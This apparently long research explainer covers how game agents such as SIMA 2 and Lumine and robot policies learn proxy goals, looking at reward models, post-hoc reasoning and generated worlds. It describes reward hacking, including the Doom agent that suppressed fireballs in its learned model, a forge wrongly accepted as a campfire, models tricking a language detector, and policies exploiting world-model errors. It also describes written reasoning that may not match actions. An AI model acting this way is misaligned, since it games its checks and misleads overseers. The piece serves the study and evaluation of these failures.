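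These rules exclude many lucky passes. But unless the wrong menu sometimes comes first, an agent that stops at the first menu it opens can still pass without recognizing the right one. The paper presents these as rules for evaluation and doesn't say whether the training rewards also follow them.

### Results

SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 on tasks in its training environments, and came close to experienced human players. The tasks started from game states that the agent hadn't seen in training, although the menus, maps and items were familiar. SIMA 2 was nearly as good as people at interacting with things and managing objects, but clearly worse at gathering resources and at combat. For example, hunting a deer in the Viking game Valheim usually means crouching, approaching from downwind and attacking quickly.

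Pretraining alone provided almost none of this ability. Without training on game data, Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2% of the automatically checked tasks and Gemini Pro on 7.0%, even though the SIMA Team put considerable effort into the prompts. The low scores support the view that understanding an instruction and acting on it are separate skills.

These figures are for Gemini models from 2025. DeepMind has since released Genie 4, the successor to Genie 3. According to a French news report from October 2026, *Google DeepMind dévoile en aperçu de recherche Genie 4*, the agent in Genie 4's worlds is Gemini 3.8 Flash, which breaks goals into steps and checks that its actions succeed.

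The team also tested SIMA 2 in two environments held out of its training. One was ASKA, another Viking game, which became available only in June 2024, so Gemini is unlikely to have learned much about it from the internet. The other was MineDojo, a set of tasks in Minecraft, which is widely discussed online. SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by over 10% in both. In MineDojo it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while SIMA 1 did so in only two, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider.

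For comparison, the team recruited people who had experience with video games but had never played these two. They counted only first attempts, because a person learns the basics of a new game within two or three tasks. On a representative subset of the tasks, these beginners succeeded about 32% of the time in ASKA and 19% in MineDojo. The team concludes that SIMA 2's performance approaches that of a person playing such a game for the first time, but cautions against reading too much into the comparison. People tended to fail because they ran out of time, whereas the agents failed because they explored poorly.

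SIMA 2 could also interpret on-screen text and emoji, which an agent that knew only the words in its game data could not have done. In The Gunk, a game about cleaning up a polluted planet, it saw the words ABSORB and HOLD on the screen and worked out that it should hold down the left mouse button to suck up the slime. With a person giving instructions, it got through the first 15 to 20 minutes of the game. It could also interpret an ax emoji followed by a tree emoji as a request to chop down a tree.

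SIMA 2 lost some of Gemini's other abilities through the game training. The team compared SIMA 2's scores on three difficult tests with those of the Gemini model without game training. The table gives each loss as a percentage of the Gemini model's score.

| Test | After imitation | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Mathematics (AIME) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
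| Science (GPQA Diamond) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

The team calls this a minor regression, which understates the loss of a quarter of the mathematics score, although reinforcement learning recovered part of it. The case for expecting fewer wrong goals from SIMA 2 depends on what it keeps from pretraining, so some loss of reasoning ability matters. But competition mathematics is a poor measure of whether an agent still understands a request to find a campfire, and the examples with emojis and on-screen words suggest that SIMA 2 does.

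Julian Togelius of New York University called SIMA 2 an interesting result because previous attempts to train one system to play several games had not succeeded. NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3* quotes him as saying that playing in real time from images alone is "hard mode". He was open-minded about using such agents for robots, but noted that the real world is both harder and easier than video games. He discussed the agent's abilities but not which goals it has learned.

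### Reasoning composed after the fact

Before SIMA 2 walked to the house colored like a ripe tomato, it wrote that the red house was its target. DeepMind's announcement of *SIMA 2* encourages users to read such a line as a report of the agent's goal, because it tells them that the agent can describe what it intends to do. Whether the description is accurate depends partly on how the agent learned to write it.

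Gemini Pro wrote the reasoning in the bridge data after a person had played the game, so the text did not cause any of the key presses next to it. Gemini Pro had the instruction and the recording, and wrote text consistent with both. When SIMA 2 plays, it writes its reasoning first, and this text becomes part of the input from which it produces its next actions.

The reasoning can therefore influence SIMA 2's actions, but the bridge data don't guarantee that it will. Every example came from a successful attempt, in which the instruction, reasoning and actions all led to the same target. A network could fit such examples by deriving the reasoning and the actions separately, each from the scene and the instruction. Its reasoning and actions would then match as long as the scene resembled those in training.

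In the town with the gray house, the agent's reasoning would reveal some mistakes but not others. If the agent misunderstood the instruction, it might write that its target was the last house on the street, and a reader would notice. But a habit of walking to the end of the street might never appear in the text. Gemini Pro's task was to explain successful play in terms of the instruction, so the agent's training probably included few or no examples of text describing such a habit.

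Reinforcement learning may have strengthened the connection between the agent's reasoning and its actions, because an agent that acts on sound reasoning should complete more tasks. But if task completion is checked by looking for a message on the screen, the agent passes whether or not its reasoning was accurate. Penalizing the reasoning directly also has risks.

Researchers could test how SIMA 2's written reasoning affects its actions by changing "red house" to "gray house" in the reasoning before the agent acts, then seeing where it goes. The *SIMA 2* paper reports no such experiment, nor a comparison of the agent's success with and without reasoning.

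An appendix to the paper describes a setup in which Gemini Pro supervised SIMA 2, watching the recent video at intervals and giving it text instructions. A user told the combined agent to do the opposite of whatever they said from then on. When the user then asked it to go right, it said it would go left and did so. Text from one model clearly controlled the other's movements, even against the user's literal words. But SIMA 2 received that text as an instruction, which it had learned to follow from a great many examples, so the result doesn't show how closely it follows its own reasoning.

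### Reported behavior and missing tests

SIMA 2 can ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous, and it confirms requests and reports when it has finished. When a user in No Man's Sky asked what some egg-shaped objects were made of, it walked over to one, read the text that appeared on screen, and answered that they seemed to be plants containing carbon.

An agent that asks questions instead of guessing could avoid some wrong goals. Asking would not help with the gray house, because "Go to the red house" is a clear instruction. The ambiguity is in the training data, which the agent has no reason to ask about.

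The failures the SIMA Team mention are poor exploration, a short memory, imprecise control and trouble with long tasks in which the agent has to verify that it has reached its goal. These are all capability problems, but a proxy goal could easily be mistaken for poor exploration. An agent that keeps looking for a campfire beside the lake may be searching badly, or it may have learned to go to lakes because that is where the campfires were in training. Neither a success rate nor a single video is enough to tell which.

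The paper and its appendices report no test in which the intended goal and a likely proxy lead to different places, and they don't report whether anyone looked for reward hacking after the reinforcement learning stage. The November 2025 announcement adds that the team worked with DeepMind's Responsible Development and Innovation Team, and that only a small group of academics and game developers would get early access. The SIMA 1 paper lists continuous safety evaluations of the agent among its precautions but gives no results. The measures it describes in detail mostly aim to keep violent or otherwise harmful games out of the training data.

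DeepMind's later publications on the project also contain no results about SIMA 2's goals. In August 2026, *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) still presented SIMA 2 as the company's current game-playing agent and announced research in EVE Online, a space game in which thousands of people share one world. The research will begin in an offline copy without human players, which limits the harm that a misbehaving agent could do. DeepMind may have tested SIMA 2's goals without publishing the results.

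### Lumine, an agent that sets its own instructions

More detail is available about the failures of a similar agent, Lumine, from the Chinese company ByteDance. *Lumine* (2025) describes how the company's researchers trained an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters to play Genshin Impact, a large fantasy game. Lumine learned by imitation in three stages. It trained first on 1,731 hours of human play, nearly all without instructions, then on 200 hours with instructions, and finally on 15 hours for which people had watched recordings and written down, in the first person, the thoughts behind the player's decisions. Because it was trained without reinforcement learning, Lumine had no reward to exploit, though it could still pick up the players' habits.

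In the last stage, Lumine's thoughts take the place of the instruction. It starts a session with one sentence telling it to complete the main story, then acts on its latest thought until it writes another. SIMA 2 reasons in addition to following an instruction from the user. Lumine's text therefore has a more direct role in setting its goals, although the annotators, like Gemini Pro, were explaining play that had already happened.

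The researchers divided the first act of the story into five parts and had each version of the agent try each part three times. Lumine succeeded in 14 of the 15 attempts. A version that hadn't gone through the last training stage succeeded in 10, and often lost track of the story when it came across a puzzle or an enemy. The thoughts probably account for much of this difference, but some of it may be due to the 15 hours of extra training, which came from the same act.

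A smaller experiment shows more directly that words can control such an agent's actions. A version without memory of earlier frames succeeded in 40% of its attempts when the researchers told it to collect iron ore, and in every attempt when they told it to hit the ore and pick up what fell out.

Lumine finished the whole act in 56 minutes, compared with an average of 53 for expert players and 78 for newcomers. It wrote 593 thoughts along the way, and the researchers found mistakes in 8.8% of them. Most often it described something that wasn't there. The next most common mistake was to assume that it had already achieved a goal. In several cases, its actions did not match what it had just written, as when an agent names the red house and then walks past it. The paper doesn't describe what Lumine did in these cases, so they could be errors in carrying out the action or signs of a competing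 goal.

While playing in a region of the game that was missing from its training data, Lumine once switched off the display that guides players to their next destination. When it tried to switch the display back on, the game registered its click as a drag. Lumine closed the menu as if it had succeeded and wandered for about two hours. It was still trying to complete the story, but had misjudged the state of the game.

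Some of Lumine's other habits came from its data. It rarely used fast travel or healed its characters, which the researchers trace to the 15 hours of annotated play, where both actions were rare. The players in the first stage often walked past other characters without talking to them. A version that skipped this stage was worse overall, but slightly better at approaching the characters it was told to talk to. Lumine's second stage included examples that went against this habit and weakened it, whereas Brown and Young's maze agents kept their early preferences through a second stage that never tested those preferences.

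The behavior that looks most like a proxy goal is walking toward the golden markers that Genshin Impact displays over the next destination. When a wall blocked the direct route, Lumine would start on a detour, see the marker, turn around and walk back to the wall. In Honkai: Star Rail, a game it had never trained on, it repeatedly tried to jump across a gap toward a marker, although characters in that game can't jump. In the recordings of human play, walking toward the marker and making progress in the story nearly always went together, so Lumine could have learned to walk toward markers for its own sake.

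The researchers offer a simpler explanation. Lumine's memory holds only the last four seconds of play and its latest thought, so halfway through a detour it no longer includes the fact that the direct route is blocked. The marker also showed the correct destination, so an agent with the intended goal and a very short memory would behave the same way. To distinguish the two explanations, the researchers would have to place a marker somewhere other than the destination named in Lumine's latest thought and see which of the two places it walks to.

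## SIMA 2 learning from its own play in ASKA and Genie 3

Lumine's habits came from the people whose play it had imitated. SIMA 2 also learned mainly from people, but in some experiments it kept practicing without human demonstrations, in the Viking game ASKA and in worlds generated by Genie 3. Gemini models chose its tasks and scored its attempts. This practice can teach the agent things its human examples didn't, but it also makes the agent's goals depend on what the scoring model scores as success.

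### A loop of three models

Each round has four steps:

1. A Gemini model, the task setter, gives SIMA 2 an instruction that it can probably carry out from the current state of the game.
2. SIMA 2 attempts the task.
3. Another Gemini model, the reward model, receives the instruction and a video of the attempt, and gives a score from 0 to 100. A score of 50 or more counts as a success.
4. The attempt and its score go into a bank of experience, which the team uses to train the next version of the agent.

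The *SIMA 2* paper doesn't specify how training uses the scores. The agent might imitate only its successful attempts, or learn from every attempt in proportion to its score. Either way, behavior that scores well becomes more frequent.

The team can change what the agent practices by rewriting the task setter's prompt. The task setter can also receive the agent's latest scores and focus on weak skills. This resembles the regret-based choice of levels in the grid games, except that the task setter relies on the reward model to identify the weaknesses. If the reward model gives high scores to an agent that pursues a proxy goal on some skill, that skill won't look weak, and the scores won't direct the task setter back to it.

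Asking for achievable tasks also favors obvious ones, such as gathering berries beside a berry bush, which an agent might do whatever its instruction.

The reward model follows a rubric that covers whether the agent completed the task and how well it avoided unnecessary actions. To write the rubric, the team used a small set of recorded attempts that people had compared in pairs, choosing the one that carried out the instruction better. The team adjusted the prompt until the model's scores agreed with these choices.

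Agreement on pairs means that the reward model tends to rank attempts as people do, but it doesn't establish that a score of 50 separates successes from failures. The team had also collected success-or-failure verdicts on recorded attempts, which could settle this, but the paper gives no error rates for the model. The rubric's directness criterion doesn't protect against a proxy goal either, because an agent that walks straight to the wrong house still meets it.

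According to DeepMind's announcement of *SIMA 2*, the loop lets the agent improve, without human demonstrations or intervention, on tasks it had previously failed. But human preferences shaped the rubric, and the team decided which kinds of skill the task setter should emphasize.

### Practice in ASKA

ASKA suited the experiment because SIMA 2 had never trained on it. The team began without the task setter, using a fixed set of tasks such as picking up sticks, sleeping in the shelter, walking to the rain collector and opening the workshop hut's menu. At first, the agent reached a score of 50 on fewer than a quarter of the tasks, but after repeated rounds of training it did so on all of them. It had learned to find unfamiliar objects such as the rain collector, and to put out a campfire.

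The reward model also scored recordings of people who had played ASKA for at least several hours, and the agent's average eventually exceeded theirs. This doesn't mean that the agent played better, because only the agent had practiced these tasks with the same reward model scoring its attempts. A person who looks around on the way to the rain collector may also lose points for directness, which hardly matters to the task.

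The second experiment used the complete loop. The team prompted the task setter to emphasize skills that advance the game, including crafting and building. ASKA's crafting menu differs considerably from those in SIMA 2's training games, and the agent struggled with it until it practiced with tasks from the task setter. People then guided the agent with instructions through ASKA's technology tree, the order in which a player unlocks new things to make. The trained agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

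The game determines the outcome of this test, since the agent either has a shelter or it doesn't, whatever score the reward model would have given the video. Progress through the technology tree is therefore the best evidence that the loop taught SIMA 2 real skills. It is weaker evidence about the agent's goals, because people chose the steps. It also doesn't confirm the scores on the fixed tasks, which came from a separate experiment. The team already had automatic checks for ASKA, but the paper doesn't report how the self-improved agents did on them.

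### How a judge's mistakes spread

An invented example shows how much the reward model's errors can matter. Suppose an agent told to go to a campfire succeeds in 20% of its attempts, and the reward model accepts 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts 180 of the 200 successes and 80 of the 800 failures. About 31% of the accepted attempts (80 of 260) are therefore failures, even though the reward model judges 90% of all attempts correctly.

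If *p* is the agent's true success rate, *t* the share of successes that the model accepts and *f* the share of failures that it accepts, the share of failures among the accepted attempts is

$$\frac{(1-p)f}{pt+(1-p)f}.$$

The problem is worst when the agent is still bad at the task. If it succeeded only 1% of the time, about 92% of the accepted attempts would be failures. This may be one reason why accepting failures tends to do more harm than rejecting successes. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) found that randomly turning some negative rewards into positive ones hurt learning far more than turning positive rewards into negative ones. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) found that, in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with no reward for following instructions did better than agents that were sometimes rewarded for instructions they hadn't followed.

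The lasting effect of the reward model's errors depends on what the accepted failures have in common. Suppose, for simplicity, that the next version of the agent reproduces the accepted attempts in the same proportions. If the errors are random, every kind of failure is equally likely to be accepted. The reward model accepts successes nine times as often as failures, so each round multiplies the ratio of successes to failures by nine, from 1:4 to 9:4 and then to 81:4. Failures soon become rare, even though the reward model is as unreliable as before.

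Now suppose that the reward model makes the same number of mistakes at the start, but they are all the same mistake. In 80 of the 1,000 attempts, the agent walks to a glowing forge, and the model misclassifies it as a campfire every time. It rejects the other 720 failures. The first batch of accepted attempts again contains 180 successes and 80 failures. From then on, the model accepts every walk to the forge but only 90% of walks to the campfire. The table compares the two cases.

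| Rounds of training | Random errors: true success | Random errors: accepted | Forge error: true success | Forge error: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 26% | 20% | 26% |
| 1 | 69% | 65% | 69% | 93% |
| 2 | 95% | 86% | 67% | 93% |
| 3 | 99% | 90% | 65% | 94% |

The agent that often goes to the forge scores higher than the one that has learned the task. After nine rounds, slightly more than half of its attempts would end at the forge, and its scores would still be rising. It would look like the CoinRun agent, but this is reward hacking because the reward itself is wrong here.

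Language models do learn to work around a consistent error in their rewards. In one experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a checker rejected every answer in English, even correct ones. The model Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and the model OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misidentify the language. The answers still had to be correct, so this error mostly delayed learning. An error like the one with the forge is worse, because it rewards an agent for not doing the task.

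Developers can make a reward model stricter. In *VLAW* (2026), which describes a method for improving a robot policy and a world model together, a vision-language model judged each attempt from 16 video frames. It accepted too many failures when it answered only yes or no, so the researchers counted an attempt as successful only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. This greatly reduced the number of accepted failures on 40 hand-labeled attempts. A threshold helps when the model is unsure, but it wouldn't help if the model confidently mistook the forge for a campfire.

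Another useful check is to pair a video with the wrong instruction, such as a walk to the campfire labeled "Go closer to the rain collector", and see how the reward model scores it. The reward models in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* often gave mismatched pairs high scores. SIMA 2's reward model is newer and may do much better, but the *SIMA 2* paper doesn't report such a test. The reward model is unlikely to have been wrong about most skills, because the agent progressed through the technology tree, but it could have been wrong about a few.

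### Worlds made frame by frame

ASKA is a single game that people had to build. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) proposed that algorithms should also create the environments an agent learns in. An AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA) would produce general AI through learning instead of relying on people to design its parts, much as evolution produced human intelligence. Clune acknowledged that this might take orders of magnitude more computing power than was available.

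According to the *SIMA 2* paper, Clune's proposal includes letting an agent learn in a "Darwin-complete" space of environments, meaning one that contains every type of environment. A neural network could provide this space if it could predict what happens next in any world. The paper presents DeepMind's Genie models as such a network. Clune later joined the SIMA 2 team.

*Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) describes how one of these models works. Genie 2 learned from a large collection of videos and starts each world from a single picture. One part of the network compresses each frame into a smaller code. A second part predicts the next code from the earlier ones and the player's latest key press or mouse movement, and a third turns the prediction back into a picture. The process then repeats with the new frame. In heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, Jack Parker-Holder,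 who leads the research, compares Genie to a language model because it generates a world step by step, whereas an ordinary video generator produces the whole clip at once.

In one demonstration, Genie 2 generated a forest with two cabins, one with a red door and one with a blue door. The researchers told an early SIMA agent to open the blue door in one run and the red door in another. A world model makes it easy to create scenes like this to test whether an agent uses its instructions.

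Genie 2's worlds stayed consistent for up to a minute, and most of the published examples lasted 10 to 20 seconds. According to Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state*, they often broke down well before a minute. Parker-Holder and colleagues' own examples of failures include a ghost that appears in a garden while the player does nothing.

*Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) reports large improvements. The model creates a world from a written description and runs in real time at 24 frames per second. Its worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes, and its visual memory goes back up to a minute. Errors still accumulate because each frame builds on the ones before it, and a two-minute walk takes 2,880 frames.

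Genie 3's worlds have no underlying 3D model or list of objects, so a program can't look up whether the agent has reached the lollipop. Reading on-screen messages, as SIMA 2's checks do in commercial games, rarely works either, because Genie 3 seldom produces legible text unless the description includes it. The practical way to provide a reward is to have a model judge the video. The agent can also do only a limited range of things in these worlds, which is a reason to begin with tasks that mostly involve navigation.

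### From city streets to forests

SIMA 2's main training used only video games and research worlds, not Genie worlds. It could still find its way to various landmarks when the team first put it in realistic-looking places generated by Genie 3. The team then trained it further in urban worlds with the self-improvement loop and kept natural worlds for testing. One training task was to find a lollipop in a candy store, and one test task was to walk to a red mushroom.

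The agent's scores rose on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also scored higher than the original SIMA 2 on most of the natural tasks, which it had not practiced. The team calls this a first, preliminary working example of an agent that learns inside a universal world model.

"Universal" is too strong a word for a model whose worlds last a few minutes and allow few actions, but the agent's improvement in natural worlds is interesting. Practice in worlds with shops and streets apparently taught it something that also helped in a forest. It may have become better at searching or at stopping once it had arrived.

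The agent may also have learned to approach whatever stands out. A lollipop in a candy store and a red mushroom on a forest floor are both likely to be conspicuous, so an agent that walked to the most colorful object could improve in both kinds of world. Testing the agent in forests as well as cities therefore doesn't show whether it learned this proxy or the intended goal. A forest where the target is a dull brown mushroom and a bright red one is nearby would show the difference.

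The paper reports the same kind of scores for the natural worlds and mentions no separate human check. If the reward model overrates something the agent learned to do in the city, the agent would probably earn undeserved points for it in the forest too. In ASKA, the shelter provided confirmation within the game that the agent had succeeded, but the Genie 3 experiment has no equivalent.

### Gemini as director

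Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced *Genie 4*, the next version after Genie 3, on October 27, 2026. Its worlds have sound and better physics, and people in them move more naturally. Users can also change a scene while it runs, for example by altering the weather or adding a character.

It's unclear whether Genie 4's worlds last longer than Genie 3's. The Indian Express's *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans* reports that scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes, double Genie 3's limit. But DeepMind earlier gave a figure of several minutes for Genie 3. The comparison may refer to Project Genie, Google's public service, where Genie 3 sessions used to end after 60 seconds. According to Google's *Genie 4 is now available*, Genie 3 sessions there can now last three minutes, and Google recommends Genie 3 to users who want longer runs.

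Objects also still change when they shouldn't. Google DeepMind's overview page, *Genie 4*, warns that details can drift and objects may not persist, especially in longer sessions, after several complex edits or when the user moves around a lot. An agent that leaves the red house to look for a key could return to find a different house. Agents may also learn to exploit such errors.

In a larger change, Gemini now helps run the generated world. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Genie 4* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash plans and checks the steps of a task and adjusts its plan when the scene changes or a user intervenes. In an experiment with a simulated robot, Gemini 4 Argon wrote a plan, and Genie 4 received the steps as captions while generating the scene.

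Parker-Holder and Fruchter pointed out that Genie 3 has no information about the agent's goal and predicts only what follows from the agent's actions. If DeepMind instead trained agents in a world model that received captions describing their plans, the agents could be rewarded for success that came from the captions. For example, given a caption in which a robot picks up a cup, the model might show the cup in the robot's hand even if the robot's movements would have missed it. Developers could avoid this by letting Gemini set up the scene and then withholding the plan from the world model.

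DeepMind has not reported any training of SIMA in Genie 4. The overview page mentions worlds where agents like SIMA can learn new skills, but only as a future application.

### Whether more worlds would separate the goals

Generated worlds could make one remedy from the earlier experiments much easier to apply. CoinRun's designers had to change a program to move the coin. With Genie, a designer who suspects that an agent just walks to the end of the street can ask for a street with the red house in the middle and a gray one at the end. A task setter could request such streets automatically if it were prompted to look for proxies that the agent might have learned. In CoinRun, moving the coin in a small share of levels was enough, although some of the other games needed a larger share.

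Without such requests, a world model will tend to reproduce things that usually appear together in its training videos. It might put the lollipops near the counter in nearly every candy store, and an agent could then learn to walk to the counter instead of looking for the lollipops. CoinRun's levels had the same weakness, but the researchers knew which coincidence they had built in, while nobody has a list of the coincidences in Genie's worlds.

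Some proxies also go unnoticed in short sessions. The shield-hoarding agent's habit became apparent only when it played for longer than it had in training. A generated world that lasts two or three minutes may end before an agent's habit stops being useful.

The models in the loop may also make the same mistakes. Suppose the agent goes to the wrong object in 10% of its attempts, and the reward model misses such errors 10% of the time. The reward model would accept a wrong object in only 1% of all attempts if its errors were independent of the agent's, but it could do so in as many as 10% if both models confuse the same objects. Some overlap is likely because SIMA 2 and its reward model are both Gemini models, and Genie 4 extends Gemini's role to the world itself. Adding more worlds of the same kind would not expose a mistake that all the models share.

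How much they overlap is unknown. The reward model takes the whole attempt as input and only has to recognize success, which is usually easier than achieving it. Further training has also made SIMA 2 considerably different from the Gemini model it started as.

A judge from outside the Gemini family would help find shared errors, as would having people watch a sample of the accepted videos. In the forge example, someone who watched 20 accepted videos from the first round would on average see about six that end at the forge.

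## Agents that exploit errors in a learned world

A person watching the accepted videos can notice that an agent went to a forge instead of a campfire. They may not notice an error in the world model, such as a video of a robot holding a cup that its hand would have missed in reality. The reward model correctly scores what that video shows as a success, and a person would agree. An agent can learn to bring about such false successes, as one did in 2018 in a learned copy of a Doom level.

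### The monsters that stopped firing

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, used a game level in which monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. They recorded 10,000 attempts by an agent that moved at random and trained a world model on the recordings. In this model, one network compressed each frame into 64 numbers, and another predicted the next frame's numbers and whether the agent would die. They then used an evolutionary algorithm to train a controller with only 1,088 parameters entirely inside the model.

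In early experiments, the agent found a way to move that kept the monsters from firing at all in some attempts. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent could move in a way that made it vanish. This doesn't work in the real game, so the agent was reward hacking through a flaw in the learned environment. The controller could search efficiently for movements that disrupted the world model's predictions because it received the model's internal state as input. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to seeing the memory of a game engine.

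The world model outputs a probability distribution with several peaks, for example one in which a monster fires and one in which it doesn't. The program draws the next frame from this distribution, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents at five temperatures and tested them in the real game.

| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
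|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

In the real game, an agent that moves at random scores 210, slightly more than the two agents that scored nearly perfectly in the learned game.

At a temperature of 0.1, the agent can avoid fireballs without exploiting anything, because the program practically never draws a frame in which a monster fires. No fireballs appear whatever the agent does, so it has nothing to learn. At higher temperatures, monsters do fire, and a movement that suppresses fireballs on one draw may fail on the next. Dodging works on most draws, so it becomes the better strategy. With too much randomness, the learned game is so erratic that the agent learns less.

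The scores in the learned game fall steadily as the temperature rises, so Ha and Schmidhuber could identify 1.15 as the best setting only by testing in the real game.

### False successes without a cheating agent

Newer world models generate video, and robotics researchers use them because practice on physical robots is slow and can damage the equipment. These models also tend to predict success too often, partly because their training data consists mostly of successful demonstrations, according to *VLAW*. *PAVXploreRL* (2026) reports that a widely used model, Ctrl-World, often predicted success when the policy failed in reality from the same starting image. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) reports that the problem is especially prominent in near misses.

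Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, offer an explanation. If the training data show only one action in each situation, a model can predict the outcome from the situation alone. To measure the effect, they altered the actions partway through successful robot demonstrations, for example by weakening the grip or opening the hand too early. They ran the altered actions to see which failed, then used a world model to rate them. The model rated 80% of 484 verified failures above 0.5, the researchers' threshold for predicting success. After further training on altered attempts, both failed and successful, that share fell to 30–43% in four separate training runs. On a physical arm, the share of failures for which the model predicted a success-like image fell from 90% to 33%.

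A model that predicts success for fewer of the failures hasn't always improved. On another group of tasks, the retrained model predicted success for only 2.5% of the failures, but it also predicted failure for 99.4% of the successes. It had hardly learned to tell successes from failures, and an agent could learn nothing useful from a world where every attempt seems to fail.

In these tests, the researchers altered the actions; no agent was looking for weaknesses. But false successes can also harm a policy that isn't looking for them. In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the method in *VLAW*, which trains a policy to imitate a mixture of real and imagined attempts. On one task, the policy's success rate fell from 59% to 46% after one round and to 14% after two. On a different task, they ran the same actions in the world model and in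 a conventional simulator. The world model's video showed the robot lifting a cup and pouring out its contents, but in the simulator the cup stayed where it was.

### Reinforcement learning on imagined attempts

Reinforcement learning adds the optimization pressure that produced the trick in Doom. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the true environment. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. But a single such pair of policies is enough to meet the definition, and training may never reach it, so the theorem doesn't rule out agents learning a great deal in an exploitable world.

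In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) began with a VLA that had seen one demonstration of each task in LIBERO, a conventional robot simulator. They trained a video world model to imitate LIBERO and let the VLA practice inside it, with a small network judging success from the generated images. LIBERO served as the real environment, so they could check the imagined results against it. The VLA learned from this practice, but during training its imagined success rate could keep rising while its success rate in LIBERO fell further behind.

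Jiang and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that small errors accumulate over a long video. By one measure of visual difference, the generated videos were almost twice as far from the recorded ones after 512 frames as after 128. The second is that the policy changes as it learns, and its actions become less like those in the world model's training data.

To limit growing errors, they start some imagined attempts shortly before the point where the policy usually fails. As an invented example, if each generated clip had a 2% chance of an error that changes the outcome, an attempt of 64 clips would have a 73% chance of containing at least one. An attempt that started from a real image eight clips before the end would have a 15% chance.

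The world model was first trained on 1,500 attempts by the original policy, then updated with 1,000 attempts by the improved one to keep up with the changing policy. The policy's success rate inside the world model then matched its rate in LIBERO more closely. On two groups of tasks, the final policy succeeded 82.5% of the time, compared with 77.5% when all 2,500 attempts came from the original policy. Without the late starting points, the success rate was 79.7%.

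The policies learned real skills despite the gap between imagined and actual success. Across all four groups of tasks, the complete method raised success from 40.5% to 69.5%. Ordinary reinforcement learning, trained directly on the same number of LIBERO attempts, reached only 44.6%. On a physical Franka arm, a policy trained in a world model of that robot's tasks succeeded in 80.0% of trials, up from 51.1%. On a less precise arm, success rose from 15.5% to 28.9%.

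Fresh data may not be the most efficient way to correct a world model. With the number of failures held equal, Xu and colleagues' model learned to separate success from failure much better from altered demonstrations than from a policy's fresh failures. The average difference between the values it gave to successes and failures was 0.124 with altered demonstrations and 0.014 with the policy's failures. A policy's failure shows how one action ended, but not how another action would have ended from the same position. This comparison concerns the world model's predictions, though, and the retrained model was no better at carrying out the tasks.

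Shorter attempts carry a risk too. Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025) generate complete attempts in *WMPO* because they consider short predictions hard to score and prone to reward hacking. If a video stops before the outcome, the reward has to rely on signs of progress, such as a hand close to the cup, which an agent can produce without finishing the task. Jiang and colleagues largely avoid this problem by skipping the beginning of an attempt and still letting it run toward an outcome. The *WMPO* reward model, however, accepts an attempt if any short clip looks successful, so one misleading clip in a long video may be enough for it to accept a failed attempt.

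Another approach is to reduce the reward for unreliable videos. Zengjue Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, trained a model to estimate how far a generated clip departs from what would really have happened. For training, they compared generated clips with recordings of the same actions in terms of appearance, depth, motion and image quality. If *R* is the original reward, *H* the estimated unreliability between 0 and 1, and α the strength of the penalty, the agent receives

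$$\hat{R} = (1 - \alpha H)\,R.$$

A success in a clip with an unreliability of 0.6 earns 0.4 instead of 1 when α is 1, and 0.82 when α is 0.3. This penalty gives the agent less reason to seek out situations where the world model is poor. It can't be too strong, because the agent may still learn something from a clip with visual flaws. The best value of α was 0.3 for two groups of LIBERO tasks and 1 for the third.

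With this penalty, average success rose from 48.7% to 63.7%. The researchers' version of WoVR, which left out the fresh data, reached 60.9%. On a physical robot, the policy succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 27 before the training, but 40 trials are too few to establish much. The detector is also a learned model, and the policy may find false successes that the detector misses.

*Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) proposes to limit both the length of imagined attempts and how far the policy can move from its pretrained behavior. Keeping the agent close to ordinary reaching and grasping makes it harder for it to adopt strange movements that the world model predicts wrongly, but also prevents it from learning skills that are very different from what it already does.

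The most favorable results come from tests on physical robots. In *World-Gymnast*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA on imagined attempts of up to 40 steps, with the language model GPT-4o judging success. They tested it on four tasks that it had not practiced in the world model. The robot put an eggplant into a blue sink in 4% of trials before this training and 72% afterward. With training in a conventional simulator, which included the test tasks, the success rate was 32%. The robot's success rate at closing a drawer was 62% both before and after training in the world model.

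When Sharma and colleagues instead trained the policy in the world model on images of the test scenes, its success at closing the drawer rose to 100%, but the policy generally got worse at the other tasks. They warn that policies may exploit "hallucinated physics", though they describe no case of this, and they recommend safety checks before deployment.

### Testing Gemini robots in generated video

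Google DeepMind has also used a world model to test policies rather than train them. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team (2025) adapted the video generator Veo 2 to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would show after each movement. They compared its predictions with more than 1,600 trials on physical robots. For ordinary scenes, they tested eight versions of a policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction from five tasks.

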